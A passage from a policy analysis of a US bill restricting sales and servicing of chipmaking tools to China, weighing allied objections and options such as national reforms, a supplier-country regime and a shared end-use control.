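ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limits on sales would speed up the company's Chinese rivals, according to Stanciuc. ASML and the bill's supporters agree that China is trying to replace foreign machines, but disagree about how much a cut-off would speed this up. The Chinese government already requires chipmakers to buy domestic tools, so a ban on new machines may add only a modest incentive. Ending servicing would probably change behaviour more, because a factory that loses repairs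 has to find a substitute at once.

Beijing has criticised the plan too. In July it denounced the decision to add the chip bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Japan's position is harder to establish, because the most prominent objections have come from The Hague and Brussels. Tokyo Electron competes directly with American toolmakers, so the argument about a level playing field applies to it more than to ASML. Japan also already faces Chinese export bans, which could get worse if it cut off Chinese factories. Its government might therefore prefer to negotiate quietly or let the Dutch lead the opposition. If it expected the bill to pass anyway, it could quickly extend its list of controlled equipment and seek certification that it had done enough.

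### Closing the gaps country by country

Allies could also adopt stricter controls by agreement, without a threat of American jurisdiction. The main gaps to close would be those that CSIS's 2025 survey found in allied controls on services and named firms. Each government could close them through its own law. For instance, the Netherlands would have to loosen the link to weapons in its law on strategic services, and Japan would have to let METI list buyers for reasons other than weapons.

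This approach respects national decisions, but it is slow and produces uneven results. A German pump maker could still sell to a factory that a Dutch one had to refuse, until Germany finished its own reform.

EU countries could act faster by adopting the broader reading of "public security" in Article 9 that Wolf and his co-authors discussed in 2022, because it needs no change to EU law. The Dutch government has since partly done this by citing public security to control chipmaking equipment that serves mostly civilian customers. The remaining step is to apply the same reasoning to controls based on an item's use instead of the type of product. Every member state with relevant suppliers would have to do so separately, because Article 10 applies only to control lists.

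### A new group of supplier countries

Another option is a regime limited to the countries that make chipmaking equipment. The obvious members would be the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea. Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime could include Taiwan and would exclude Russia. Members could also address backfilling directly by agreeing not to approve sales that another member has refused, a rule Wassenaar lacks.

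A regime like this would not need a treaty, since Wassenaar's lists have no legal force until governments adopt them. South Korea's amended Foreign Trade Act already recognises cooperation equivalent to the older regimes. In the EU, the Commission might be able to add the group's entries to Annex I under its broad reading of Article 17, but only if all member states, including those that make no chip tools, accepted the commitment. Otherwise the Dutch and German governments would have to use national lists.

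Each member would probably still have a veto, but this matters less than at Wassenaar because a supplier that disagrees with a control can undermine it even without a formal vote. The larger limitation is that these legal routes all work by adding items to control lists. To cover the pump, members would also have to agree on an end use and then write it into their own laws.

### A shared end-use definition

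The closest negotiated equivalent to the American control would be a common definition of the restricted end use. Governments could require a licence for any item if the exporter knows, or the authorities have told it, that the item is for a facility that produces advanced-node chips. They could take the technical thresholds from the US rules and exempt factories owned by companies from partner countries.

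Allied governments could keep the control country-neutral by applying it to all destinations and issuing a general licence for exports to factories in places such as Taiwan and the United States. A Dutch pump maker could then supply TSMC without applying for individual licences, but would need one to supply SMIC's advanced plant.

| Jurisdiction | What the definition would require | Main obstacle |
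|---|---|---|
| European Union | A new article in the dual-use regulation, modelled on Article 5 | Likely years of negotiation |
| Netherlands, acting alone | A ministerial measure under Article 9 | Proportionality, and competitors in other EU countries |
| Japan | A new condition in the Export Trade Control Order and METI's ordinances | Showing a threat to international peace and security |
| South Korea | A situational licence without the link to weapons | Little sign of political support |
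| United Kingdom | An extension of the enhanced military end-use control | The current control requires work for the armed forces or security services |

The definition would work much better with a shared list of facilities. Exporters could look up a customer instead of guessing what its production lines make, and every competitor would have the same information. The MATCH Act would require American officials to compile such a list for Congress, but the substitute lets them put part of their report in a classified annex. Allied exporters would benefit only if governments agreed to publish the names.

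A definition based on what a facility makes would still require less of allies than the bill does. It would leave out SMIC's older plants and most Chinese toolmakers, as well as repair work unless governments adopted a separate rule on services. An ally that adopted this definition could argue that it had covered the factories that matter most for AI, but American officials could not easily certify its controls as a full match.

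An amendment to the EU regulation would also almost certainly come too late. The original bill allows at most 240 days, including the extension, and the substitute allows at most 300. Officials may grant the extension only if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones. A formal proposal to amend the EU regulation might qualify. The Netherlands would have to adopt an end-use control on its own first, and leave the EU to follow, to meet the deadline with that kind of control.
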